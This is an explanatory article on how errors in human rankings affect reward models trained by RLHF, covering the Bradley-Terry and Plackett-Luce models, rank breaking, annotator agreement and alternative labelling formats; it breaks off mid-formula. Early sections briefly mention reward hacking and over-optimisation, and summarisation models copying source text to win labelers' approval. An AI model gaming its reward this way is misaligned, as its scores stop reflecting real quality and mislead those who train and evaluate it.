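# Label noise in human rankings and its effect on reward models

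## How human rankings train a reward model, and what counts as a wrong label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and say which they prefer. Developers collect these judgements and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. The reward model then scores the language model's responses during training, covering far more of them than people could.

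People give these judgements in two main formats. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses and picks the better one. In a full ranking, or listwise feedback, a person orders all K responses to a prompt from best to worst. Ranking yields many more comparisons per task, but may also yield more wrong ones. These errors, usually called label noise, are recorded preferences that differ from what the same person or population would say under careful judgement. The simplest measure of label noise is the flip rate, ε, the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the correct one.

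### From sampled responses to a trained model

Writing a reward by hand, instead of learning one, often goes badly. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that experts then have to turn an ambiguous aim into a precise formula, and that a poor formula can lead to reward hacking, where the system scores highly through behaviour its designers did not foresee. Asking people for preferences is easier, but the difficulty is then in getting good answers from them.

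InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is the standard example of training a reward model on human rankings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers, using about 13,000 prompts paired with answers, mostly written by hired contractors. Next they sampled several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, had the contractors rank the responses, and trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on the rankings. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the fine-tuned model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained in this last step is called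 the policy.

The last step ran for 256,000 answers and used no human labels, so any errors in the reward model were now part of the training target. The researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting model. They did this to guard against over-optimisation, which is training against a reward model past the point where its score still tracks real quality.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had labelers rank between four and nine responses per prompt to speed up data collection. The interface first showed each response alone and asked the labeler for a quality score from 1 to 7 and answers to yes/no questions, such as whether the response followed the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers left tied pairs out of training. Ties therefore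 remove the hardest judgements from the data, and a labeler who never uses them leaves those judgements in with nearly random labels.

OpenAI employed about 40 contractors as labelers and picked them partly for how well their rankings matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Even after this screening, two labelers disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons.

### From a choice to a number: the Bradley-Terry model

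To train on a preference, one needs an assumption about how people's choices depend on quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and σ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the two rewards, the reward margin, enters the formula. At a margin of 0 the choice is an even bet. At a margin of 1 people pick the better response 73% of the time, at 2 they do so 88% of the time, and at 4 the figure is 98%.

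Fitting works by maximum likelihood. For each recorded comparison, with winner w and loser l, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,w) - r(x,l)\big)$$

and training adjusts the reward model to make the average loss as small as possible. The loss is close to zero when the reward model already places the winner far ahead, and large when it places the loser far ahead. Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, remark, so a reward has no natural zero. OpenAI fixed one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

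### From a list to a number: the Plackett-Luce model

The Plackett-Luce model, which takes its name from work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975, extends the same idea to rankings. It treats a ranking as a sequence of choices. The person picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of the remainder, and continues until none is left. At every stage each remaining response has a chance of selection proportional to the exponential of its reward. For the order y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K the probability is

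$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With K = 2, the product has a single factor, e^{r(x,y₁)} / (e^{r(x,y₁)} + e^{r(x,y₂)}). Dividing top and bottom by e^{r(x,y₁)} gives 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))}), which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Under the model, rankings often contain reversals even when nobody misreads or misclicks anything. Suppose four responses A, B, C and D have rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The chance that A comes first is 64%. Given that, B comes second with probability 67%, and given both, C beats D with probability 73%. The probability of the correct order is the product of these, 31%, so more than two thirds of the rankings would contain at least one reversal. On average, about one of the six pairs in each list would be reversed.

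### Rank breaking

A more familiar alternative to the Plackett-Luce formula is rank breaking, which splits a ranking of K items into the K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons it implies. The ranking A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D gives six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, and C over D. A ranking of nine responses gives 36. Each tied pair removes one comparison, so a ranking of five responses with one tied pair gives nine instead of ten.

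Ouyang and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to every pair of responses to a prompt and averaged it over the K(K−1)/2 pairs. They kept all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs. The labeler never made most of these comparisons as separate decisions. Someone who orders nine responses produces 36 training labels, many of them for pairs that the person may never have looked at side by side.

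### Who collects full rankings now

The best-known public successor was OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort to build an open conversational dataset. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how volunteers dragged replies into order of preference. The project asked for three rankings of each set and merged them with a variant of Tideman's method, a voting rule that counts how many people prefer each item to each other item, then locks in the strongest preferences first, skipping any that would create a cycle. If two people rank A ≻ B ≻ C and one ranks B ≻ A ≻ C, the merged order is A ≻ B ≻ C. The project then broke the merged rankings into pairs, using the same loss as InstructGPT. Merging can therefore overrule one person's preference, whether it was a slip or considered dissent. The collection settings published with OpenAssistant allow at most two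 replies to any message, and a ranking of two is a single pairwise comparison, but the settings varied over the project, so the data may well include longer lists.

Practice varies in work from 2025 and 2026, and some projects still ask people to rank whole lists of responses. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building reward models for Chinese, has annotators score each response, compare those with equal scores in pairs, assemble a complete ranking with ties allowed, and then check it against the original scores. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles both images and text, describes listwise human preferences on a five-point scale, where an existing reward model suggests an order before the annotators start. It also describes lists ranked without human judgement, in which correct, well-formatted answers come first, wrong but well-formatted answers come next, and wrong,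 badly formatted answers come last.

Other developers have annotators compare only two responses at a time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) paired responses from two different models to each prompt and required three to five independent annotators per sample, from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. MultiPref, the human dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) used for its language experiments, is also pairwise, with four annotations per comparison, each recording whether the preference was clear or slight. Neither design yields many comparisons per sitting, but collecting several judgements of the same pair shows where annotators disagree.

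Rankings are also used outside reward modelling. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt, and the company used the results to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. In *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues built on that study and ran a follow-up in which people ranked three responses. They split those rankings into pairs for analysis and, like the InstructGPT team, left out ties.

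Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompted a model to explain and then rank every response, with ties allowed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models assist the human annotators, and human-verified labels guide the automatic annotation. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the responses and people check some of the results.

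On this evidence, pairwise collection seems more common than full ranking for large open datasets of human preferences, though some projects still collect full rankings. This is an impression from published projects, not a count, and commercial developers publish too little about their current collection to settle the question. "Ranking" also covers different tasks. Annotators for *Cheems* build an order from scores and direct comparisons, while annotators for Seed1.5-VL start from an order that a machine has suggested, so there is little reason to expect the same errors from both.

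### Four things that a "wrong" label may be

Suppose B ranks above A in the data, but A looks better on careful review. Several quite different events could have caused this mismatch.

The most obvious kind of wrong label is a slip, where the labeler preferred A but recorded B because of a misclick, a misread sentence or a response dropped into the wrong slot. The same person would correct it if asked again.

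A near-tie, by contrast, leaves hardly anything to correct. When two responses are about equally good, the recorded winner depends on chance, and the same person may well answer differently tomorrow. Hitzig and colleagues scored responses against criteria that participants had written, then measured how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. Large gaps in score predicted the preference fairly well, while small gaps behaved like near-ties. Some of that unpredictability probably comes from differences between people rather than wavering within one person, but the pooled figures cannot separate the two.

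Other disagreements come from stable differences of taste. One person wants a direct recommendation on a contested question and another wants both sides, and each would give the same answer after a week's thought. OpenAI found disagreements of this sort in its survey and said they revealed "value tradeoffs and cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone". Whether such a label counts as noise depends on whose preference the reward model is meant to capture. A label that is correct for the person who gave it is an error if the model is meant to capture the majority's preference and the majority disagrees.

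Systematic bias pushes many labels in the same direction. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers not to rank replies by length or by their own beliefs, presumably because people tend to do both. The instructions can also introduce bias. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to prioritize helpfulness when ranking the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a labeler ranked a helpful but slightly false answer first, the label was correct under the training instructions but wrong by the standard OpenAI says it really cared about.

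### Which of these the probability models already allow for

Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce both account for near-ties. When two responses have nearly equal rewards, both models predict a preference near 50/50, so some reversals between them are expected. Treating every such reversal as a corrupted label would count the same randomness twice.

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for slips such as misclicks. Under the model, the chance of a reversal falls towards zero as the reward margin grows, but a misclick is about as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one. At a margin of 6, the model predicts reversals in roughly 0.25% of comparisons. If people also slip 2% of the time, the observed rate will be about 2.2%, nine times as high. The model can fit that higher rate only by shrinking the margin.

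A reward model can represent some differences of taste. If 70% of people always prefer A to B and the rest always prefer B, the model can represent the split as though one person chose A with probability 0.7. This can fail with three or more responses. If three equal groups rank the responses A ≻ B ≻ C, B ≻ C ≻ A and C ≻ A ≻ B, then two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If all three pairs occur equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same reward, as it would if everyone were indifferent.

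Systematic bias is the hardest case, because the data may look normal. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the recorded preference frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. (Closeness here means Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.) If labelers consistently favour longer answers, a reward model that scores longer answers higher is therefore the correct solution to the fitting problem, and more data of the same kind will only make it more confident.

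### How the noise spreads over the data

A flip rate averaged over a whole dataset gives little information about where the errors are, so researchers distinguish several patterns of noise. Uniform noise has the same flip rate everywhere, as when an experimenter reverses a random 10% of the labels in a clean dataset. It is the easiest pattern to analyse, but real labelers seldom produce it.

When label noise is annotator-dependent, the error rate varies from person to person. OpenAssistant kept a "Trollboard" of the users with the most negative labels, reports and down-votes, so that moderators could inspect their contributions first. It also got a large share of its data from a few very active users, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values. One careless or eccentric ranker in that group would do more damage than hundreds who contribute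 only occasionally.

Instance-dependent noise depends on the prompt and the responses. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, people checked the automatic labels on mathematics and coding questions against known answers and downgraded incorrect responses. This check was not always possible for more subjective tasks, where some noise may remain, according to the paper. A reward model trained on these labels would learn from cleaner labels for mathematics and coding than for advice or style.

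The last pattern is position-dependent noise, in which the error rate varies with the place in the ranking where the person makes the judgement. It has no counterpart in a single pairwise comparison. A labeler ranking nine responses might choose the best one carefully, identify the two that are plainly bad, and place the other six in whatever order they appear on the screen. The comparisons that involve the top response or the bottom two would be mostly sound. The 15 comparisons among the middle six would be close to guesses, but after rank breaking they would look the same in the training set as the other 21.

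## Why ordering a whole list is harder than choosing between two responses

Choosing between two responses takes one judgement, while ordering nine takes many, and the labeler also has to decide which responses to compare and when to stop checking. There are K! = K × (K−1) × … × 1 ways to order K responses, so a strict ranking can carry up to log₂(K!) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. That is 1 bit for two responses, 4.6 for four and 18.5 for nine.

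A comparison of two responses yields at most one bit of information. Someone who sorts nine responses by comparing two at a time may therefore need 19 comparisons, even with the best method. Rank breaking then turns the list into 36 pairwise labels, about half of which are inferred from the others.

### The work inside one ranking

Ranking a list takes much more reading than comparing a pair. If each response is 300 words long, a labeler reading 240 words a minute needs two and a half minutes to read a pair and over eleven minutes to read a list of nine. By the ninth response, few labelers will remember the first in detail, so they must either reread it or rely on a vague impression. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (Checco and Demartini, 2016) reports a milder form of this problem among crowd workers who scored paintings with any positive number they liked. Many found the scale hard to manage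 because they had to remember all their earlier scores. The InstructGPT labelers could refer to their scores when ranking, since they first rated every response from 1 to 7, but in a list of nine at least two responses must share a score.

Labelers usually have to weigh several criteria, which can conflict. If helpfulness, accuracy and style each put three responses in a different order, a labeler who favours whichever response wins on two of the three criteria can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, just as three groups of people with different tastes can. In a pairwise task, they can keep applying that rule without noticing the cycle. To produce a ranking, they have to give one criterion priority, perhaps halfway through the list, and another labeler may well choose a different one.

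Ranking a list also requires the labeler to separate responses of nearly equal quality. If quality scores fall at random between 0 and 1, two responses are a third of the scale apart on average, while neighbours in a ranked list of nine are only a tenth apart. The typical pair among the list's 36 is no harder to judge than a pair drawn at random, but the whole order is correct only if the labeler gets all eight neighbouring pairs right. If those judgements were independent and each had a 90% chance of being correct, the whole order would be correct 43% of the time. At 75% each, that falls to 10%.

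A strict ranking records a winner for every pair of responses, even when the annotator has no clear preference. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), annotators comparing two responses could say that neither was better, and they did so 20% of the time. At that rate, annotators would have no clear preference in about seven of the 36 pairs in a list of nine responses.

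People who face this much work look for shortcuts. One is to pick the best and worst responses and then fill in the middle. Another is to judge by a feature that is easy to spot. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarise articles and found that the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. They suspected that some labelers had checked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Those labelers only had to pick the best of four summaries, and a longer task would presumably make such a test more tempting.

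The evidence on fatigue is thin. In *Human-powered Sorts and Joins*, Marcus, Wu and colleagues (2011) looked for it among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers who did more tasks were, if anything, slightly more accurate, though the amount of work explained less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. But each task, judging whether two photographs showed the same celebrity, took only seconds, and people who were tired or struggling may have left early, so the result is weak evidence about someone reading a ninth long answer. Workers did seem reluctant to sort long lists. Sorting tasks with five items per group took about 20 minutes, those with ten took over an hour, and those with twenty were still unfinished when the researchers gave up after several hours. Every task paid one cent regardless of length, so the low pay may have put workers off as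 much as the difficulty.

The order in which responses appear may also affect how annotators judge them, but a real difference in quality can look like an order effect. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, annotators preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The first responses were probably better, since the same annotators also scored them higher when rating each response alone, giving top marks to 23% of them against 16% of the second responses. A list offers more room for order effects than a pair does, especially where a machine has already suggested an order, as it did for the Seed1.5-VL annotators. Shuffling the responses separately for each labeler stops the effect from favouring the same response every time, but it doesn't make each labeler's list more accurate.

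### Why raw agreement misleads

An agreement rate is the share of judgements on which two annotators give the same answer. Agreement rates from different formats are on different scales, so comparing them directly does not show whether ranking is noisier than choosing between two responses.

Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. The researchers agreed with each other on about 60% of these choices. They agreed with the hired labelers on 38% when judging positive sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. These figures can't be compared directly with the roughly 75% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers, because two people choosing at random agree 25% of the time when they have four options and 50% when they have two.

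The usual correction is a statistic called kappa. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With p_e at 25%, the researchers' 60% becomes 0.47, while their agreement with the hired labelers becomes 0.28 on summaries and 0.17 on sentiment. (This assumes that all four options were equally popular, since Ziegler and colleagues give only the raw rates.) For comparison, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their raw agreement was 71.4%, and their kappa was 0.43. After the correction, 60% agreement on four options is slightly better than 71.4% agreement on two.

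Agreement is harder to measure for full rankings than for choices between two responses. Two people who order four responses at random produce identical lists one time in 24, and with nine responses one time in 362,880, so exact matches are a poor measure of agreement on long lists. Researchers often use Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 75% agreement on pairs gives a tau of 0.5, and the 50% agreement expected by chance gives 0.

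Even corrected figures are only roughly comparable. Allowing ties changes how often people agree by chance. If answers split 43%, 37% and 20%, as in Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 36% of the time. Agreement also depends on how similar the responses are. Ziegler and colleagues drew all four options from the same model, so many were similar, and they blamed this for much of the disagreement even among people who understood the task in the same way. A fair test therefore has to use the same items in both formats, preferably with the same people.

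### Experiments with more than one format

No experiment described here had the same people judge the same long texts both as full rankings and as separate pairs. The closest is a small Google study, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), which used six trained annotators with at least six months' experience judging summaries. In one condition, the annotators picked the best of five summaries of a document. In the other, they chose as many of the top summaries as they liked and ranked them. Each condition covered 500 documents, with three annotations per document.

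Annotators took longer to rank summaries than to choose only the best one, and they agreed less on which was best, with average kappa falling from 0.59 to 0.46. But the ranking condition also used a new interface, which included a tool for highlighting words, while the annotators had used the old interface for six months. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 ranking annotations, so unfamiliarity seems to account for part of the gap, and perhaps all of it. Gooding and colleagues also found that agreement was related to how often annotators changed their first choice before submitting, so these changes may be a useful sign of a hard judgement.

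Other experiments show that sorting can be accurate. Marcus and colleagues had crowd workers put 40 squares in order of size. Workers sorted them in small groups, with ties allowed, and the researchers took a majority vote of at least five answers for every pair. The combined order matched the true sizes perfectly (a tau of 1.0), whether the groups had five squares or ten. When workers instead rated each square on a seven-point scale, tau averaged 0.78, but rating took only 8 tasks, compared with 78 for sorting in groups of five. However, squares have only one relevant property and need no reading. When the researchers turned to animals, agreement fell as the question became vaguer, from "adult size" to "dangerousness" to how much the animal "belongs on Saturn". In three runs of the Saturn question, a rock came near the start, in the middle and at the end. These results suggest that vague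 criteria cause problems even though ordering ten items at once is not a problem in itself.

A robotics experiment found a lower error rate when people compared groups of video clips than when they compared pairs. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked ten people with experience of reinforcement learning to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop. They spent 21 minutes comparing two clips at a time and another 21 minutes using an interface that let them choose two groups of clips and say which group was better. The group interface produced 86.7% more preferences on average, and 10.8% of them were wrong according to the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% for pairs.

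Applying this to written responses calls for caution. Ten participants is a small sample for a difference of two percentage points. Judging that one group of clips beats another is also easier than ranking the clips within each group, because individual misjudgements partly cancel out. The participants could choose what to compare and may have picked clearer contrasts. Their criterion was also simple, with movement to the right coming first and height breaking ties. Most of them rated the group interface as more useful but harder to use, and the person who trained the best robot called it "more cognitively demanding". In simulations where both formats supplied the same number of preferences, machine-suggested groups did worse than pairs, which suggests that much of the benefit of groups came from supplying more preferences.

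Most other format experiments compare pairwise choices with ratings. They matter for rankings because people often treat pairwise choice as the easy, reliable baseline, but its advantage varies considerably. In the test closest to reward modelling, Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 postgraduate computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses by rating each response separately and by choosing between the two. Each student used both formats on the same material, and two students judged each item. Students agreed on the preferred response 59% of the time when they chose directly (kappa 0.40) and 54% of the time when the researchers derived the preference from the ratings (kappa 0.38). Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that they have no evidence that pairwise choice is easier.

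People's choices matched the preferences implied by their own ratings only 60% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50. Most items that caused serious disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Some of what looks like noise in a ranking may therefore come from the ranking format and disappear in another format.

Comparing pairs works better than rating in several other studies. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality stayed closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs than when they gave scores. The correlation between individual and consensus rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), which used videos of computer-generated gestures, reports a kappa of 0.23 for pairs and 0.14 for ratings. Comparing pairs was also about six seconds faster per page. But *Modeling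 Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparisons among eight participants, because reading the captions took up much of the time in either format. Reading would presumably take up an even larger share of the time with long chatbot answers.

Checco and Demartini had about 600 crowd workers judge ten paintings by star ratings, by free numerical scores and by all 45 pairwise comparisons. They then built a ranking from each set of answers and asked each worker which of the three rankings, shown unlabelled, best captured their views. The ranking from pairs was the clear favourite 243 times, against 107 for stars and 98 for numerical scores. Workers also tended to favour whichever format they had used last, perhaps because they remembered those answers best. Still, pairs had an advantage because that ranking drew on 45 answers per person,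 while the others drew on ten each. The pairs also took the longest to complete.

### What one list does better than many pairs

The main argument for rankings is that they save reading time. A labeler who compares nine responses in separate pairs has 36 pairs to judge and 72 responses to read, because each response appears in eight pairs. At 300 words each, that is 21,600 words, against 2,700 for a single list. The labeler also has to understand the prompt, which may be long, and Ziegler and colleagues offered four options partly so that this effort would produce more than one comparison. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the common claim that ranking five responses is faster than labelling all ten pairs. It gives no timings, but the claim is very likely true, since the labeler reads 5 responses instead of 20. However, the ten labels taken from a ranking may not be as good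 as ten collected separately.

Seeing the whole range also gives people a standard for judging each answer. A mediocre answer may look excellent beside a terrible one, and a labeler who sees only that pair cannot know how either one compares with the rest. Participants in the robot experiment liked the overview for this reason. Marcus and colleagues displayed ten sample images above their rating task to give workers a sense of the range.

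However, the guide goes too far in saying that a model trained on rankings learns an absolute reward scale. Rewards have no natural zero under either the Plackett-Luce or the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking also doesn't record how far apart the responses are. The list looks the same whether the labeler thinks the best response is much better than the second or only slightly better.

### The contradictions a ranking cannot record

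Separate comparisons can contradict each other by running in a loop. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith called a loop of three responses a circular triad, and in 1940 they proposed counting such loops to measure how consistent a judge is. If a labeler compares every pair among K responses, and response i wins a_i of its comparisons, the number of circular triads is

$$d = \frac{K(K-1)(K-2)}{6} - \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2}$$

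The first term counts all sets of three responses. In every set without a loop, exactly one response beats the other two, and the sum counts those sets. Subtracting the sum from the first term gives the number of loops.

Suppose the correct order of four responses is A, B, C, D, and the labeler gets every pair right except that they record D over A. The responses then have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so the number of circular triads is d = 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2. If the labeler's only mistake is instead to record C over B, the wins are 3, 1, 2 and 0, and d = 4 − (3 + 0 + 1 + 0) = 0, because the labels are consistent with the order A, C, B, D. Circular triads are therefore good for detecting a careless answer on an easy pair, but they can't reveal a single swap of neighbours.

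A ranking can never contain a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This is partly an advantage, because a labeler who notices a contradiction while sorting can fix it. But the format also keeps contradictions out of the data when the labeler doesn't notice them. A labeler who compares nine responses in pairs and answers all 36 at random will produce 21 circular triads on average, out of 84 sets of three, and will be easy to catch. If the same labeler puts the nine responses in random order instead, the list will contain no contradictions. A dataset of rankings may therefore look cleaner than a dataset of pairs even when its labels are worse.

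Comparing several people's rankings reveals some of the contradictions that a single ranking hides. Marcus and colleagues found that answers from different workers could form loops, so they ordered items by how many comparisons each had won. They also avoided sorting methods such as Quicksort, which skip most comparisons, because inconsistent answers made the results unpredictable. A person ordering nine long texts is likely to skip most comparisons too, so one early misjudgement can put a response in the wrong part of the list, with no later comparison to correct it.

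### Easier ways to ask

The difficulty comes from the length of the list and the requirement for a complete order without ties, so a project can use shorter lists or accept incomplete rankings or ties. For lists of four and nine responses, the table shows the most information each kind of answer can carry and the number of pairs it settles.

| What the labeler gives | Bits (K = 4) | Pairs settled (K = 4) | Bits (K = 9) | Pairs settled (K = 9) |
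|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 2.0 | 3 of 6 | 3.2 | 8 of 36 |
| Best and worst | 3.6 | 5 of 6 | 6.2 | 15 of 36 |
| Full ranking | 4.6 | 6 of 6 | 18.5 | 36 of 36 |

The simplest change is to use shorter lists. Twelve lists of three can cover every pair among nine responses once. Labelers would read 36 responses, four times as many as for a single list but half as many as for separate pairs. Nobody would have to keep more than three responses in mind at once, and contradictions between the lists would show up. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) describes a similar design with short lists that may overlap, and tests it in simulation. The simulated judges are more accurate on pairs that are further apart, up to a limit of 99%. But the paper counts ordering a list as the same amount of work as comparing one pair, which understates the work of ordering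 lists when people have to read long answers.

Allowing ties means annotators don't have to invent an order, but it also lets them avoid hard decisions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from zero to about a quarter across annotators, and those who used more ties agreed less with the consensus. The paper suggests that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, but the correlation doesn't establish whether ties caused the disagreement or less skilled annotators used more of them. Either way, a project that allows ties should probably track how often each annotator uses them.

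Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four responses, which removes the need to sort them. Their training loss used the first factor of the Plackett-Luce formula, the probability that the chosen response comes first, and ignored the order of the other three. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much information is lost by asking only for the best option. In simulated driving and lunar-landing tasks, the system learned as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five. This is consistent with the amount of information each answer can carry, which is 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 for the choice. The ranking also requires examining two fewer options. However, the simulated judge followed the Plackett-Luce model at every step. A ranking would be less valuable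 if a person chose the top option carefully and rushed the rest, and lower ranks may well be less reliable in practice.

Best-worst scaling asks people to pick the best and worst items in a small set, usually of four. With four items, these two choices settle every pair except the middle two, so a full ranking would add only one comparison, probably a hard one. An item's score is commonly the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) tested the method on 3,207 English words and short phrases, which crowd workers judged for how positive or negative they were. The researchers collected about 64,000 annotations with this method and as many with a nine-point scale. They randomly split each set of annotations in half, scored the terms from each half, and checked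 how well the two sets of scores agreed.

The correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% of the annotations. The gap was much wider for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale. Individual workers were also inconsistent on the rating scale, changing their rating 37% of the time when they rated the same term twice.

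This is good evidence for using best-worst scaling instead of ratings, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not compare it with full rankings or with separate pairs. Later projects used it on somewhat longer texts. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) applied it to whole tweets, and *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) applied it to pairs of sentences. The 2021 paper gives a rule of thumb that N items need about 2N sets of four for reliable scores. These texts are all far shorter than a typical chatbot answer, and a labeler has to read four of them to pick the best and the worst. In *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models* (2020), Lombardo, Boiardi and colleagues rejected the method for crowd workers because each vote is more complex and researchers have less control over which pairs people compare. They used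 plain pairs in several rounds instead, and kept only the highest-scoring items for each new round.

Combining ratings with carefully chosen pairs is the most developed version of this idea. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding the k best items in a large pool on a small budget. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down takes little effort and gives a rough idea of an item's quality, but it may mean different things to different people and cannot separate close contenders. A pairwise comparison can separate them, but most random pairs, such as the two worst items, are a waste of effort. The algorithm relies more on ratings at first, then shifts towards comparisons between items near the cutoff. Each answer also updates the estimates for items the evaluator did not see. If A has beaten B and C has beaten D, a new result of B over C raises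 the estimate for A and lowers the one for D. This provides some of the indirect comparisons that a ranking implies, without anyone having to sort a list.

Goldberger and Rudi tested their algorithm only in simulation, where it beat the few existing alternatives. Marcus and colleagues had tried a simpler version with real workers fifteen years earlier. They started with ratings of the 40 squares, then had workers re-sort five squares at a time, moving along the list. Tau passed 0.95 after fewer than 30 extra tasks, and the order became perfect with about half the tasks that sorting alone required. For animals ordered by adult size, 20 extra tasks raised tau from 0.76 to 0.90, measured against the order that full sorting had produced.

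Finding the best few items is not quite enough for training a reward model, which also has to score bad and middling responses. An algorithm that concentrates its comparisons near the top would show that many of the other responses are weaker, but would give the reward model little evidence about which of them was worse.

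## Which positions in a ranking hold the most errors

Economists and market researchers looked for errors in rankings long before anyone trained a reward model. They ask people to rank products or policies and usually analyse the answers with the Plackett-Luce model, which they call the rank-ordered logit. They often describe each item by its attributes, such as price, and estimate a coefficient for each attribute. An item's reward is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by its coefficient, so halving all the coefficients halves all the reward margins.

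If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the same rewards govern every choice in the list. Fitting the model to first places alone should then give roughly the same coefficients as fitting it to whole rankings, but with more uncertainty. In 1982, Chapman and Staelin found that the coefficients could change considerably as they added lower ranks. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that each extra rank often pulls the coefficients closer to zero.

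The usual explanation for this attenuation is position-dependent noise. People know what they like best but are less sure, or less careful, about the order of things they like less. Chapman and Staelin noted that lower ranks add data, but noisier data. They suggested using only the top few ranks, going only as far down as the coefficients stayed stable.

### A separate scale for each choice

Hausman and Ruud's model keeps the lower ranks but lets each choice have its own level of noise. It adds a scale, λ_k, to the k-th choice in the Plackett-Luce formula:

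$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_k r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\lambda_k r(x,y_j)}}$$

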